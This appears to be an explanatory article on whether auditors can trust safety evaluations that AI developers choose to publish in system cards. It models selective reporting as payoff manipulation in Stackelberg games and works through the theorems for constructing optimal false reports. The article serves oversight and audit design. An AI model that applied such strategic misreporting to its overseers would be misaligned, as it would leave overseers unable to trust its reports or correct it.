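# Can auditors trust safety results that a developer has selected? Inducible distributions in Stackelberg games as a model of selective reporting

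## Safety evaluation reports and games in which one side commits first

In a system card, an AI developer describes how it tested a model for dangers and what it found. "Model card" and "model report" mean much the same thing. Developers usually publish the card when they release the model, and the longest cards have more than two hundred pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, covers seven areas, including catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, the model's honesty, and its performance at office work.

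The developer writes the card and runs most of the tests. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house and used outside evaluators for some of the rest. It uses the results in deciding whether to launch, and others read them too. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes published results as evidence that builds public trust in safety claims and lets third parties check the methods. Some developers share further details with national AI safety institutes. Anthropic links its risk framework to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, so regulators also have an interest in the results. An auditor, in the broad sense, is anyone who must act on the developer's report, such as a regulator or an outside evaluator.

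Much can depend on these documents. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, for example, covers models that could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. The company judged, with some stated uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the threshold. It came to the same conclusion about the next version in November. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complained that readers could not tell what higher score would have triggered the threshold.

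### Where the developer has a choice

A developer has to decide which tests to run. For models that do not advance the frontier, Anthropic may leave out costly studies such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task, reasoning that the results would probably not change its risk assessment. It also plans to drop a test in which models design DNA fragments that evade screening at gene synthesis companies, because it doubts that a good score means a biologically viable design. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it retired two tests of prompt injection, an attack that plants malicious instructions in material the model reads, because recent models had saturated them. These are ordinary scientific reasons, but a developer could also give them for dropping a test whose results had begun to look bad, and a reader who never sees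 the score has little evidence for telling the two cases apart.

The choice of test prompts can bias a comparison between models. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, using attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. Those earlier models refuse fewer of the prompts than Astra does, which OpenAI says is expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This reduces the worry that Astra had only learned one attacker's patterns, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

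Developers also choose which version of a model to test. Anthropic saves snapshots at various points in training and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. In its work on known biological weapons, it took several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals would have made the model look less capable than it was. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks without the safeguards that surround the model in its products, but left the protections for minors on when it tested responses to users under 18. The right version depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what a model could do if misused needs a version that does not refuse. By testing a version that refuses, a developer that wanted a low danger score could get one without reporting a false number.

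The format of a test can also affect whether it shows a difference between models. Reed and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's report on o3, a model released in April 2025. In the Virology Capabilities Test, models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a format with a single correct choice, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later required models to identify every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The single-choice format may have been too easy to show o3's improvement over o1. SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report came out, so the case is not evidence that OpenAI chose its format to get a particular result.

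Anthropic changed its own implementation of the same test in 2026, and the ranking of two of its older models reversed. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but on the new version they scored 0.55 and 0.59. Anthropic published both sets of scores and considers the differences too small to mean anything, which is plausible.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so someone has to decide how many runs to make, which to count and how to summarise them. Reed and colleagues compared model reports with STREAM, a checklist under which reports should give the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and representative statistics such as the mean or the maximum. The choice of statistic can greatly change how safe a model appears. OpenAI found that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, averaged over queries. If attempts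 were independent, an attacker with a hundred tries would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

Developers also throw out runs that went wrong. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, nineteen days after it published the card, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. Correcting such errors is reasonable, but a developer that checked for misconfigurations only when its scores were disappointing would produce a flattering record, even though every figure in it was true.

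The developer's last choice is what to publish and how prominently. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI removed a comparison plot "to reduce confusion" and recorded the removal in a change log. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the evaluations behind its risk classifications from "additional informational assessments". Readers cannot always fill a gap by running the tests themselves. The Norwegian research institute Simula examined the system card for two earlier Anthropic models. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists the obstacles to reproducing several of the strongest results: internal testing frameworks, proprietary methods, large computing budgets and configurations that the public cannot use. Simula found similar practices across the industry.

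### What a reader can infer

Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others because of what they show. Because the definition depends on motive, a developer that drops a saturated test to save space is not reporting selectively, though an outsider may not be able to tell the difference. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that selective reporting can make even a technically rigorous evaluation misleading, and that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to influence what gets reported.

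The same published score can support quite different conclusions, depending on how the developer chose it. Suppose that a test yields a danger score between 0 and 100, that every score in the range is equally likely, and that the developer runs the test five times and publishes one score. If it picks the run at random, the published score will average 50, but if it picks the lowest, the average will be about 17. To correct for this, a reader must know both that the developer published the lowest score and how many times it ran the test, because the lowest of twenty scores would average less than 5.

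When an auditor sees only the results that a developer chose to show, statistics alone cannot determine what the auditor can infer from them. The developer chooses with the auditor's reaction in mind, since a good report may bring a quick approval or a lighter inspection. The auditor can also set its policy knowing that the developer will adapt to it. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another in this way, and in one of its standard models, one player commits first and another responds.

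### Stackelberg games

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much a player values an outcome. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees the commitment and responds. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, and the classic case is a large firm competing with a small one. Researchers have since applied the model to allocating defensive resources, where a defender commits to a pattern of protection and an attacker observes it before choosing a target.

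*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) uses a finite version of the game, in which the leader has m actions and the follower has n. These actions form the rows and columns of a table. If the leader picks row i and the follower picks column j, the leader receives L(i, j) and the follower receives F(i, j).

A single action is a pure strategy. The leader may also commit to a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each row, and leave the final choice to chance. The follower then knows the probabilities but not the row that will come up. Write x for the mixed strategy and x₁, x₂ and so on for the probabilities of the rows. If the follower picks column j, the leader's expected payoff is the average of the entries in that column, weighted by those probabilities:

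L(x, j) = x₁·L(1, j) + x₂·L(2, j) + … + xₘ·L(m, j)

The follower's expected payoff F(x, j) has the same form. A best response to x is a column j that maximizes F(x, j). Several columns may tie, so the best responses form a set, BR(x).

A leader who knows the follower's payoffs can work out BR(x) for every x and choose its commitment accordingly. The outcome is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), which consists of a commitment x and a column j in BR(x) such that no other commitment, paired with any best response to it, would give the leader more. The word "strong" refers to the tie-breaking rule, under which a follower with several equally good columns picks the one the leader prefers. Birmpas and colleagues justify this standard assumption by noting that a leader can often enforce it with a tiny change in its strategy, although that does not work in every game.

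One can find an SSE by taking the columns one at a time. For each column, one finds the commitment that gives the leader the highest payoff among those to which that column is a best response. The best of these commitments across all columns, paired with its column, is an SSE.

### A worked example

Birmpas and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a two-by-two game. The leader's payoff matrix is R and the follower's is C, which contains a number α between 0 and 1.

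| | Follower picks column 1 | Follower picks column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks row 1 | leader 1, follower 0 | leader 0, follower α |
| Leader picks row 2 | leader 0, follower 1 | leader 0, follower α |

The leader gains only if it plays row 1 and the follower plays column 1. The follower wants to play column 1 when the leader plays row 2. It can also play column 2, which gives it α whatever the leader does.

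Let x now be the probability that the leader plays row 1. Column 1 gives the follower 1 − x, the probability of row 2, and column 2 gives it α. Column 1 is therefore a best response as long as x is at most 1 − α. Within that range the leader earns x, so it does best at x = 1 − α. If x is any higher, the follower switches to column 2 and the leader gets nothing. In the SSE, the leader plays row 1 with probability 1 − α and the follower plays column 1, so the leader earns 1 − α and the follower earns α.

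With α = 0.2, the leader plays row 1 with probability 0.8 and earns 0.8, while the follower earns 0.2 and is indifferent between its columns. If the follower picked column 2, the leader would earn 0 and would do better to play row 1 with probability 0.79. A probability of 0.799 would be better still, and so on toward 0.8, so there would be no best commitment. The tie-breaking rule avoids this problem.

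In this example, when α lies strictly between 0 and 1, committing first raises the leader's payoff from 0 to 1 − α and leaves the follower's at α. If both players instead chose at the same time, a leader that expected column 1 with any positive probability would play row 1 for certain, and the follower would then prefer column 2. The follower therefore plays column 2 in every stable outcome of the simultaneous game, so the leader earns 0 and the follower earns α.

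All this assumes that the leader knows α. A leader who knows nothing about the follower's payoffs can still secure its maximin value, the highest payoff it can guarantee whatever the follower does. To calculate it, take each commitment, find the column that would hurt the leader most, and choose the commitment for which this worst case is least bad:

M = the maximum over x of the minimum over j of L(x, j)

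In the example, M is 0 because the follower can choose column 2, where the leader earns 0 whatever it commits to. In other games, mixing rows can raise the guarantee. If the leader earned 1 when the row and column numbers matched and 0 otherwise, either row alone would guarantee 0, but an even mix of the two would guarantee an expected payoff of one half. M depends only on the leader's own payoffs, so nothing the follower reports about itself can change it.

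In the theorems of Birmpas and colleagues, the leader is the player who commits to a strategy first, even if the other player supplied information earlier. The leader knows its own payoffs but has to learn the follower's, either by observing how the follower responds to various commitments or by observing the payoffs themselves. The follower controls this information and may falsify it. The leader then chooses a commitment based on what it has learned, and the follower responds. On this reading, an auditor who studies a system card and then commits to a rule for inspection or approval would be the leader, and the developer would be the follower, even though the developer publishes first. The roles could be reversed if, for instance, a developer committed to a testing policy and a regulator then decided how to respond.

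## Theory: which outcomes a false report can bring about

Birmpas and colleagues work out how much a follower can gain by misreporting its payoffs to the leader. In their model, the follower may report any payoff matrix. The leader takes the report as true, computes a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE) from it and commits accordingly. The follower then plays the column it would play if the report were true, but it earns its true payoffs, F.

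A follower can also make a false report through its actions. If the leader learns by watching responses, the follower can mislead it by responding as if it had different payoffs. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, call this deception "imitative" and consider it almost impossible to detect in many settings, because the follower always behaves as its reported payoffs require.

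In a game written as a table, an outcome is a commitment x paired with a column j. An outcome is inducible if some report makes it a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE).

### A false report in the two-by-two game

In the two-by-two game described earlier, the follower's payoff from column 2 is α. After an honest report, the follower plays column 1 and also gets α.

Suppose the follower reports α = 1. Column 1 then appears to be a best response only if the leader never plays row 1. In the SSE that the follower hopes for, the leader commits to row 2 and the follower plays column 1, for a true payoff of 1. If the true α is 0.2, the lie raises the follower's payoff from 0.2 to 1 and lowers the leader's from 0.8 to 0.

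This lie can fail because, if α were 1, the leader would earn nothing whatever it did, so it has no reason to prefer row 2. It might play row 1 for certain, and the follower, acting as it reported, would have to play column 2 and earn only 0.2. In the 2021 journal version of their paper, Birmpas and colleagues therefore have the follower report a number β strictly between α and 1. The leader then plays row 1 with probability 1 − β, and the follower plays column 1 and earns β. If the follower reports 0.99, for example, it earns 0.99 and the leader earns 0.01.

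In both versions, the follower exaggerates how good its alternative is. The leader then believes that column 2 is attractive to the follower, so it offers better terms to keep the follower on column 1.

### Which outcomes are inducible

The main theorem of Birmpas and colleagues is that an outcome (x, j) is inducible exactly when

L(x, j) ≥ M

where M is the leader's maximin value. The follower's true payoffs do not appear in the condition. They determine which outcome the follower wants, but have no effect on which ones it can bring about.

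The leader must get at least M in any SSE that a report leads to, because it can always choose its maximin commitment. That commitment gives the leader at least M in every column, including whichever column the report makes a best response. A commitment that gives the leader less than M is therefore not its best, so the outcome is not an SSE.

The other half of the proof uses a threat. Suppose the follower could announce any rule for responding to commitments. To induce (x, j), it would promise to play column j if the leader commits to x, and to play the column that is worst for the leader after any other commitment. By the definition of M, any other commitment then gives the leader at most M, so the leader has no reason to deviate if x gives it at least M.

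However, some such rules cannot come from any payoff matrix. Each column's expected payoff is linear in the leader's commitment, so a column that is a best response to two commitments is also a best response to every commitment between them. A follower whose responses broke this pattern might reveal that its report was false. The proof therefore requires a payoff matrix that makes the threat work.

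### Building the false matrix

Let G be the reported payoffs and let v = L(x, j) be the leader's payoff in the outcome the follower wants. If v is the most the leader can get when the follower plays column j, the follower can report a G that is 1 everywhere in column j and 0 elsewhere. The leader will then expect the follower to play column j whatever the leader commits to, so x will be one of the leader's best commitments.

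Otherwise the follower has to discourage the commitments that would give the leader more than v. Let w be the column, among those other than j, that is worst for the leader when it plays x. For any commitment y, the follower reports

G(y, k) = −L(y, k) for every column k other than j

G(y, j) = −L(y, w) + v − L(y, j)

Replacing y with a single row i gives the entries of the matrix. Outside column j, the follower claims to want exactly the opposite of what the leader wants. Its claimed payoff from column j falls as the leader's payoff from that column rises.

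One can check the result in three steps:

- At x, the terms v and L(x, j) cancel, so column j pays −L(x, w). No other column pays more, because w is the worst of them for the leader. Column j is therefore a best response to x.
- If column j is a best response to some other commitment y, it must pay at least as much as column w. This requires v − L(y, j) to be zero or more, so the leader earns at most v.
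- If some other column is a best response to y, it is the worst for the leader among the columns other than j. The leader then earns at most what it could guarantee itself if the follower never played column j.

The construction works without changes when this last guarantee is no more than v. In the two-by-two game, suppose the follower wants the outcome at row 2 and column 1, so v is 0. The formula gives −1 and 0 in column 1, and 0 and 0 in column 2. This is the report α = 1 with 1 subtracted from every entry, which doesn't change any best response.

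When the leader could guarantee itself more than v against the other columns, threatening to play them is not always enough. The follower can then also use column j as a threat. The leader cannot guarantee itself more than M, and M is no greater than v, so for any leader strategy where every other column would give the leader more than v, column j must give it v or less. The follower therefore needs to report payoffs that make column j its best response there. It can do this by multiplying the term v − L(y, j) by a suitable positive weight and, in some games, by reporting payoffs for certain columns that are so low it would never play them. Birmpas and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, to show that a suitable choice always exists.

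A three-by-three game from the paper shows why the weight matters. The table below lists the leader's payoffs from the paper and the reported payoffs given by its formula with a weight of 2. The follower wants the leader to mix rows 1 and 2 evenly while the follower plays column 1. This would give the leader ½, which is also the leader's maximin value.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
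| Row 1 | leader 0, reported 0 | leader 1, reported −1 | leader 1, reported −1 |
| Row 2 | leader 1, reported −½ | leader −½, reported ½ | leader ½, reported −½ |
| Row 3 | leader 1, reported −1½ | leader ½, reported −½ | leader −½, reported ½ |

If the follower could play only columns 2 and 3, the leader would choose row 1 and earn 1. The false report makes column 1 the best response to row 1, so the leader would earn 0 from row 1. With a weight of 1, the leader could still earn 0.6 by playing the rows with probabilities 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25, but with a weight of 2, no commitment earns it more than 0.5.

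### Finding the best lie

Because the theorem reduces inducibility to one inequality, the follower does not have to search through all possible matrices. It takes each column j in turn and solves

maximize F(x, j)

subject to L(x, j) ≥ M, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ = 1, and no xᵢ below 0

It then picks the column with the highest result and builds the matrix that induces that outcome. The objective uses the follower's true payoffs. Each problem is a linear program, meaning that the objective and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computing M takes one more linear program. Computers solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. The follower can always do at least as well as by telling the truth, because the honest SSE is inducible.

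This example uses the earlier game, in which the leader earns 1 for matching numbers and has a maximin value of ½, with the follower payoffs below.

| | Follower picks column 1 | Follower picks column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks row 1 | leader 1, follower 4 | leader 0, follower 5 |
| Leader picks row 2 | leader 0, follower 0 | leader 1, follower 1 |

Column 2 is better for the follower in both rows. A leader that knows this plays row 2, and each player earns 1. To find the best lie, let x be the probability of row 1. In column 1, the follower earns 4x and the constraint requires x to be at least ½, so the best value is 4, at x = 1. In column 2, the follower earns 1 + 4x and x can be at most ½, so the best value is 3. The follower should therefore report that it prefers column 1 in both rows, which leads the leader to play row 1 and earns the follower 4.

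The follower has to play column 1 to stay consistent with its false report, although column 2 would now give it a payoff of 5. A false report also need not harm the leader, which gets 1 in this example with either report.

The calculation assumes that the follower knows the leader's payoffs. Chen and colleagues show that the follower can start without this knowledge. In their model, the follower submits false payoff matrices and can check, for each one, whether a particular outcome is an SSE of the resulting game. It can find its best false report in polynomial time, using a polynomial number of checks. The leader responds to every report as if it came from a new follower. This is plausible on an online platform where one user can open many accounts, but much less so when the two sides know each other and the reports keep changing.

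### What the theorem guarantees the leader

The theorem guarantees the leader an expected payoff of at least M if it commits optimally against the report and the follower acts as reported. But the leader could have secured M without any report, and in the two-by-two game a lie can remove nearly all of what the leader would gain from an honest report. Birmpas and colleagues point out that earlier work on security games, in which a defender allocates protection against an attacker, found that the attacker's best lie leaves the defender with exactly its maximin value. In other games, such as the matching game above, the follower's best lie may leave the leader with more than its maximin value.

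The floor also holds only if the follower keeps acting as it reported. If the leader in the matching game plays row 1 and the follower then plays column 2 to earn 5, the leader earns 0, which is below its maximin value of ½. To guarantee ½ on average whatever the follower does, the leader has to play the even mix and give up the chance of earning 1.

The leader cannot use the floor to test whether a report is true, because honest and false reports both lead to an SSE that gives the leader at least M. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the same outcomes are inducible whether the leader asks about the follower's payoffs or watches its responses, so watching does not help either.

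### Game trees

A table works well when each player makes a single choice, but a tree is more natural when the players take turns. Each branching point belongs to the player who moves there, and each path ends in an outcome with a payoff for both players. *Optimal private payoff manipulation against commitment in extensive-form games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2025) studies false reports in games of this kind, called extensive-form games, where both players can see all earlier moves. The leader still commits before play begins by announcing what it will do at each of its branching points, even if the follower makes the first move in the tree.

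A full strategy in a tree also covers points that play never reaches, so many pairs of strategies can lead to the same result. Payoffs depend only on where the game ends, so it is simpler to ask which probability distributions over final outcomes a report can bring about. These are the inducible distributions. The theorem for tables does not carry over directly to trees, because each final outcome in a tree has one reported payoff, which leaves the follower fewer possible lies. Rewriting the tree as a table could produce an enormous table, and it would let a false report give different payoffs to two cells that stand for the same final outcome.

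In a small example game, the follower first chooses to stop or continue. If the follower continues, the leader chooses A, B or C.

| Final outcome | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 |
| A | 4 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 5 |

If the follower is honest, the leader commits to A. The follower continues, because 2 is better than 1, and the leader gets 4.

Suppose the leader can make only pure commitments, with no randomising. Its maximin value comes from working backwards from the ends of the tree, taking the leader's highest value wherever the leader moves and the leader's lowest value wherever the follower moves. In this game, the choice between A and B is worth 4 to the leader and stopping is worth 1, so the value at the start is 1. An outcome is inducible exactly when it gives the leader at least this starting value. Stop, A and B all meet this condition,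 and the follower prefers B. The follower can induce B by reporting that it gets 3 from stopping. The leader then expects that committing to A would make the follower stop, leaving the leader with 1, so it commits to B and gets 2. The false report raises the follower's payoff from 2 to 4.

The proof builds the false report one branching point at a time. Where the leader could leave the path to the desired outcome, the follower claims payoffs opposite to the leader's, so leaving gets the leader no more than its maximin value. Where the follower moves, it can usually threaten to take the branch with the lowest maximin value for the leader. If the desired outcome lies in that branch, the follower makes every other branch look worse and builds the threat further down. The algorithm computes the maximin value, picks the follower's favourite among the outcomes that give the leader at least that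 value, and fills in the false payoffs, all in time proportional to the size of the tree.

### When the leader can randomise in a tree

If the leader can also randomise at its branching points, giving the leader at least its maximin value is no longer enough to make a distribution inducible. Suppose the leader moves first and goes left or right. On the left, the follower chooses between outcomes worth 6 and 2 to the leader, and on the right, between outcomes worth 4 and 2. The leader's maximin value is 2. An even mix of the outcomes worth 6 and 4 would give the leader 5 on average, but no report can induce this mix. The report would have to make the follower choose the outcome worth 6 on the left and the one worth 4 on the right, but then the leader would always go left.

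The full condition works down the tree from the start. Where the leader moves, every branch it takes with positive probability must give it the same expected payoff, because otherwise the leader would drop the worse ones. This payoff must be at least the leader's maximin value at that point, and the distribution within each branch must be inducible in that branch alone. Where the follower moves, it takes a single branch. Either the distribution must be inducible within that branch alone, or the leader's expected payoff must be at least the lowest of its maximin values in the branches the follower does not take. In the second case, the follower can threaten to take one of those other branches if the leader changes its probabilities.

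Stopping provides such a threat in the game above. An even mix of B and C gives the leader 1 and the follower 4.5. The leader would like to shift probability from C to B, since B gives it 2 and C gives it nothing. But if the follower reports that stopping is worth 4.5, any such shift would make the follower stop, which would give the leader no more than 1. The earlier lie, that stopping is worth 3, does less well when the leader can randomise, because the leader can mix A and B evenly, which gives each player 3.

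The follower's best inducible distribution never needs more than two final outcomes. We can plot each final outcome as a point, with the leader's payoff on the horizontal axis and the follower's on the vertical. Any mix of several outcomes lies inside the polygon they span. Moving up or right from the mix leads to an edge of the polygon, where a mix of just two outcomes gives both players at least as much. A higher payoff for the leader cannot weaken the follower's threat, so the new mix is still inducible. If the leader was mixing branches that gave it equal payoffs, the follower can pick the branch it prefers, and the same argument applies there.

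A search for the best lie can therefore check only single outcomes and pairs. For each pair that the leader could mix, it finds the probabilities that maximize the follower's true payoff while giving the leader enough to satisfy the conditions. The running time is at most proportional to the number of branching points times the square of the number of final outcomes.

Every outcome that is inducible under pure commitment remains inducible when the leader can randomise, so the follower's best inducible payoff never falls. In the stopping game it rises from 4 to 4.5. But the follower gets 4.5 only if the leader chooses the right equilibrium. If the follower reports that stopping is worth exactly 4.5, the leader could instead commit to A and let the follower stop. The leader would earn 1 either way, but the follower would then get only 1.

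## Theory: when the report leaves only one equilibrium

In the stopping game, the follower's best false report helps the follower only if the leader, who has two equally good commitments, picks the right one. Birmpas and colleagues think it unrealistic to assume the follower can influence this choice, because the leader moves first.

A game can have many strong Stackelberg equilibria (SSEs). They all give the leader the same payoff, since each is the best the leader can do, but the follower's payoff can vary widely among them. An outcome is inducible even if it is only one of several SSEs under the reported payoffs. For games written as tables, Birmpas and colleagues therefore call an outcome (x, j) strongly inducible if some reported payoff matrix makes it the only SSE. A leader that believes the report and calculates correctly will then choose x.

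### A game in which the follower cannot secure a good outcome

Birmpas and colleagues show how far apart the two definitions can be with this game:

| | Follower picks column 1 | Follower picks column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks row 1 | leader ¼, follower ½ | leader 1, follower 0 |
| Leader picks row 2 | leader 0, follower ½ | leader ⅓, follower 0 |
| Leader picks row 3 | leader ¼, follower 1 | leader ⅔, follower 0 |

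The follower would most like the leader to play row 3 and the follower to play column 1. This outcome is inducible because it gives the leader ¼, the leader's maximin value. The follower can induce it by reporting that column 1 is its better choice in every row. But when the follower plays column 1, the leader also gets ¼ from row 1 or any mix of rows 1 and 3. If the leader chooses row 1, the follower gets only ½.

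To rule out row 1, the follower would have to report that it prefers column 2 for some commitments. The leader gets at least ⅓ when the follower plays column 2 and at most ¼ when the follower plays column 1, so the leader would choose one of those commitments and the follower would get 0. The follower's best inducible payoff is therefore 1, but its best strongly inducible payoff is 0.

The follower can get more than 0 by reporting honestly. Under its true payoffs, column 1 is better for it in every row, so an honest report also leaves the leader indifferent between rows 1 and 3, and the follower gets between ½ and 1. If it insisted on a unique SSE, it would be certain to get 0, which is at least ½ less. A cautious follower might do better to compare reports by the worst SSE that each one allows.

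### Ties in the leader's payoffs

The two entries of ¼ in column 1 cause the trouble in this game. Birmpas and colleagues call a leader's payoff matrix max-degenerate if the highest payoff in some column appears in more than one row. They point out that such a tie has probability zero if the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1.

Real payoffs are not random draws, however. A leader that only cares whether a result passes or fails will have many equal payoffs, so ties may be common in practice. Ties do not always hurt the follower, though. In the first two-by-two game, the leader gets 0 in both rows of column 2, which makes its matrix max-degenerate, but the follower's lie, a β strictly between α and 1, still leads to a unique SSE.

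### Getting close to the best payoff

Without such ties, the follower may still be unable to secure its best inducible payoff exactly. Birmpas and colleagues give this example:

| | Follower picks column 1 | Follower picks column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks row 1 | leader 1, follower ¼ | leader 0, follower ⅓ |
| Leader picks row 2 | leader 0, follower ¼ | leader 1, follower ½ |
| Leader picks row 3 | leader ½, follower 1 | leader ¼, follower 1/6 |

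If the follower is honest, the leader plays row 2 and the follower plays column 2, so the leader gets 1 and the follower gets ½. The follower would prefer row 3 and column 1, where it gets 1 and the leader gets ½. This outcome is inducible because ½ is the leader's maximin value, which it can guarantee by mixing rows 1 and 2 evenly.

One report that induces it gives column 2 a payoff of 0 in every row, and column 1 payoffs of −1, 1 and 0 in rows 1, 2 and 3. Column 1 then appears to be a best response whenever the leader plays row 2 at least as often as row 1. The leader can get at most ½, either by playing row 3 or by mixing rows 1 and 2 evenly. Under the even mix, the follower's true payoff is ¼ from column 1 and 5/12 from column 2, both less than the ½ it would have got by reporting honestly.

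No other report solves the problem. If column 1 is a best response to the even mix, the leader gets ½ from that mix, the same as from row 3. If column 2 is the only best response, it is still a best response when the leader plays row 2 slightly more often. The leader would then get more than ½, so it would no longer choose row 3.

The follower can avoid the tie by accepting slightly less than 1. Suppose it raises its claimed payoff for row 3 and column 1 from 0 to 1/24. The leader can now mix row 1 into row 3 with probability up to 0.04 before the follower would switch to column 2. The maximum gives the leader 0.52, more than any other commitment, and the follower's true payoff is 0.97. If the follower claims 1/99 instead, the leader plays row 1 with probability 0.01 and gets 0.505, while the follower gets 0.9925.

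### Why a small sacrifice is enough

Birmpas and colleagues prove that if the leader's matrix is not max-degenerate, then for any positive ε the follower can find a report with a unique SSE in which the follower's payoff is within ε of its best inducible payoff. The computing time is polynomial in the size of the game and in the number of digits needed to write ε.

The proof starts from the follower's best inducible outcome, (x\*, j). The next step is to find the commitment x that maximizes the leader's payoff in column j while reducing the follower's payoff by at most ε.

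If no such commitment is better for the leader than x\*, then x\* must already be the leader's best commitment in column j. Otherwise the leader could move slightly toward a better one and gain while barely reducing the follower's payoff. Because the matrix is not max-degenerate, only one row gives the leader its highest payoff in column j, so the follower can report that it always prefers column j and lose nothing. The follower's lie in the earlier matching game is of this kind, so its payoff of 4 is secure.

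Otherwise the leader gains some positive amount δ by moving from x\* to x, and the follower aims for (x, j). Let v = L(x, j), and let w again be the column other than j that is worst for the leader at x. As in the construction for inducible outcomes, the follower reports the opposite of the leader's payoffs in every column except j. For any commitment y, its claimed payoff from column j is

G(y, j) = −L(y, w) + a·(v − L(y, j)) − h(y)

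Only the term h is new. It is zero at x, positive at every other commitment that would give the leader exactly v in column j, and never negative. It makes column j slightly too unattractive for the follower to play at those other commitments, so no other commitment ties with x. For h to exist, x must be a corner of the set of commitments that give the leader v, meaning it is not a mix of two others in the set. The proof shows that one can always choose such a corner.

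The weight a deals with the other columns. Birmpas and colleagues set it to

a = (2 × the largest absolute entry in the leader's matrix + the number of rows) / δ

With a weight this large, the follower switches to another column only where column j would give the leader at least v − δ, its payoff at x\*. The maximin condition then ensures that the leader gets at most v − δ from the follower's response, so the leader loses at least δ by choosing a commitment that makes the follower switch.

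The follower's security depends on this margin. In the example, the leader gets 0.52 from the commitment that the follower wants and 0.50 from the even mix of rows 1 and 2. A leader whose estimates are off by a few hundredths could easily choose the even mix, which would leave the follower worse off than if it had reported honestly. The margin shrinks as the follower gives up less of its own payoff, so the follower might do better to give up more against a leader that makes mistakes. The theorem does not cover this, because it assumes that the leader calculates exactly. It also assumes that the follower will play column 1 at the chosen commitment, where its reported payoffs from the two columns are equal.

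### Unique outcomes in game trees

For games with several moves, Chen and colleagues apply the stricter definition to the final outcomes. A probability distribution over final outcomes is strongly inducible if some report makes every SSE lead to it. There can still be several equilibria, as long as they all lead to that distribution. In the stopping game, for example, the follower can report that it values stopping most. The leader may then commit to A, B, C or any mix of them, but the follower will always stop.

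Chen and colleagues call a follower optimistic if it aims for the best inducible distribution and trusts the leader to choose the right equilibrium, and pessimistic if it considers only reports that lead to a unique distribution. Other work, such as *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026), uses these terms to describe how an indifferent follower breaks ties.

The test for strong inducibility starts at the top of the tree. Suppose first that the leader can make only pure commitments, so the distribution is a single final outcome.

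- Where the leader moves, the outcome must give the leader strictly more than the maximin value of every other branch. It must also be strongly inducible within its own branch.
- Where the follower moves, one of two conditions is enough. Either the outcome gives the leader strictly more than the lowest maximin value among the other branches, or it is strongly inducible within its own branch.

The inequalities have to be strict. If the leader could guarantee itself the same payoff in another branch, it might go there instead.

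A small tree shows how much can depend on a tie. The leader first goes left or right. On the left, the follower chooses between X and Y, and on the right the game ends at Z.

| Final outcome | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| X (left) | 3 | 1 |
| Y (left) | 2 | 0 |
| Z (right) | 2 | 5 |

If the follower is honest, the leader goes left and the game ends at X. To get to Z, the follower can claim to prefer Y to X. The leader then expects 2 whether it goes left or right. If the leader goes right, the follower gets 5. If the leader goes left, the follower has to choose Y to stay consistent with its report and gets 0, which is less than it would have got by telling the truth.

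Z is inducible but not strongly inducible, because its value to the leader is 2, which does not exceed the left branch's maximin value of 2. X is the only strongly inducible outcome, so a pessimistic follower gains nothing by lying. If Z were worth 2.1 to the leader, the same lie would always lead to Z.

### When the leader can randomise

If the leader can randomise at its branching points, the follower still needs to consider only distributions with one or two final outcomes. For any strongly inducible distribution with more outcomes, Chen and colleagues find another with at most two that is at least as good for both players.

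The test uses the same strict inequalities, with the leader's expected payoff in place of its payoff from a single outcome. There are two further requirements:

- If the leader moves at the top of the tree, it must take a single branch there. To mix two branches it would have to be indifferent between them, and it could then take either one for certain.
- If the distribution has two outcomes, they must be worth different amounts to the leader. Otherwise the leader could put all the probability on whichever outcome the follower claims to like at least as much, and the follower would still go along with it.

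The leader may still mix outcomes lower in the tree, as it does in the stopping game. In that game, the even mix of B and C gives the leader 1, the same as stopping, so it fails the strict inequality. Suppose instead that the follower reports that stopping is worth 4.45 to it and is honest about everything else. The leader's best commitment is then to play B with probability 0.55 and C with probability 0.45. This gives the follower 4.45 and the leader 1.1, which is more than the leader gets if the follower stops. The follower can get as close to 4.5 as it likes by reporting a value closer to 4.5, but it cannot guarantee exactly 4.5, so it has no best strongly inducible distribution.

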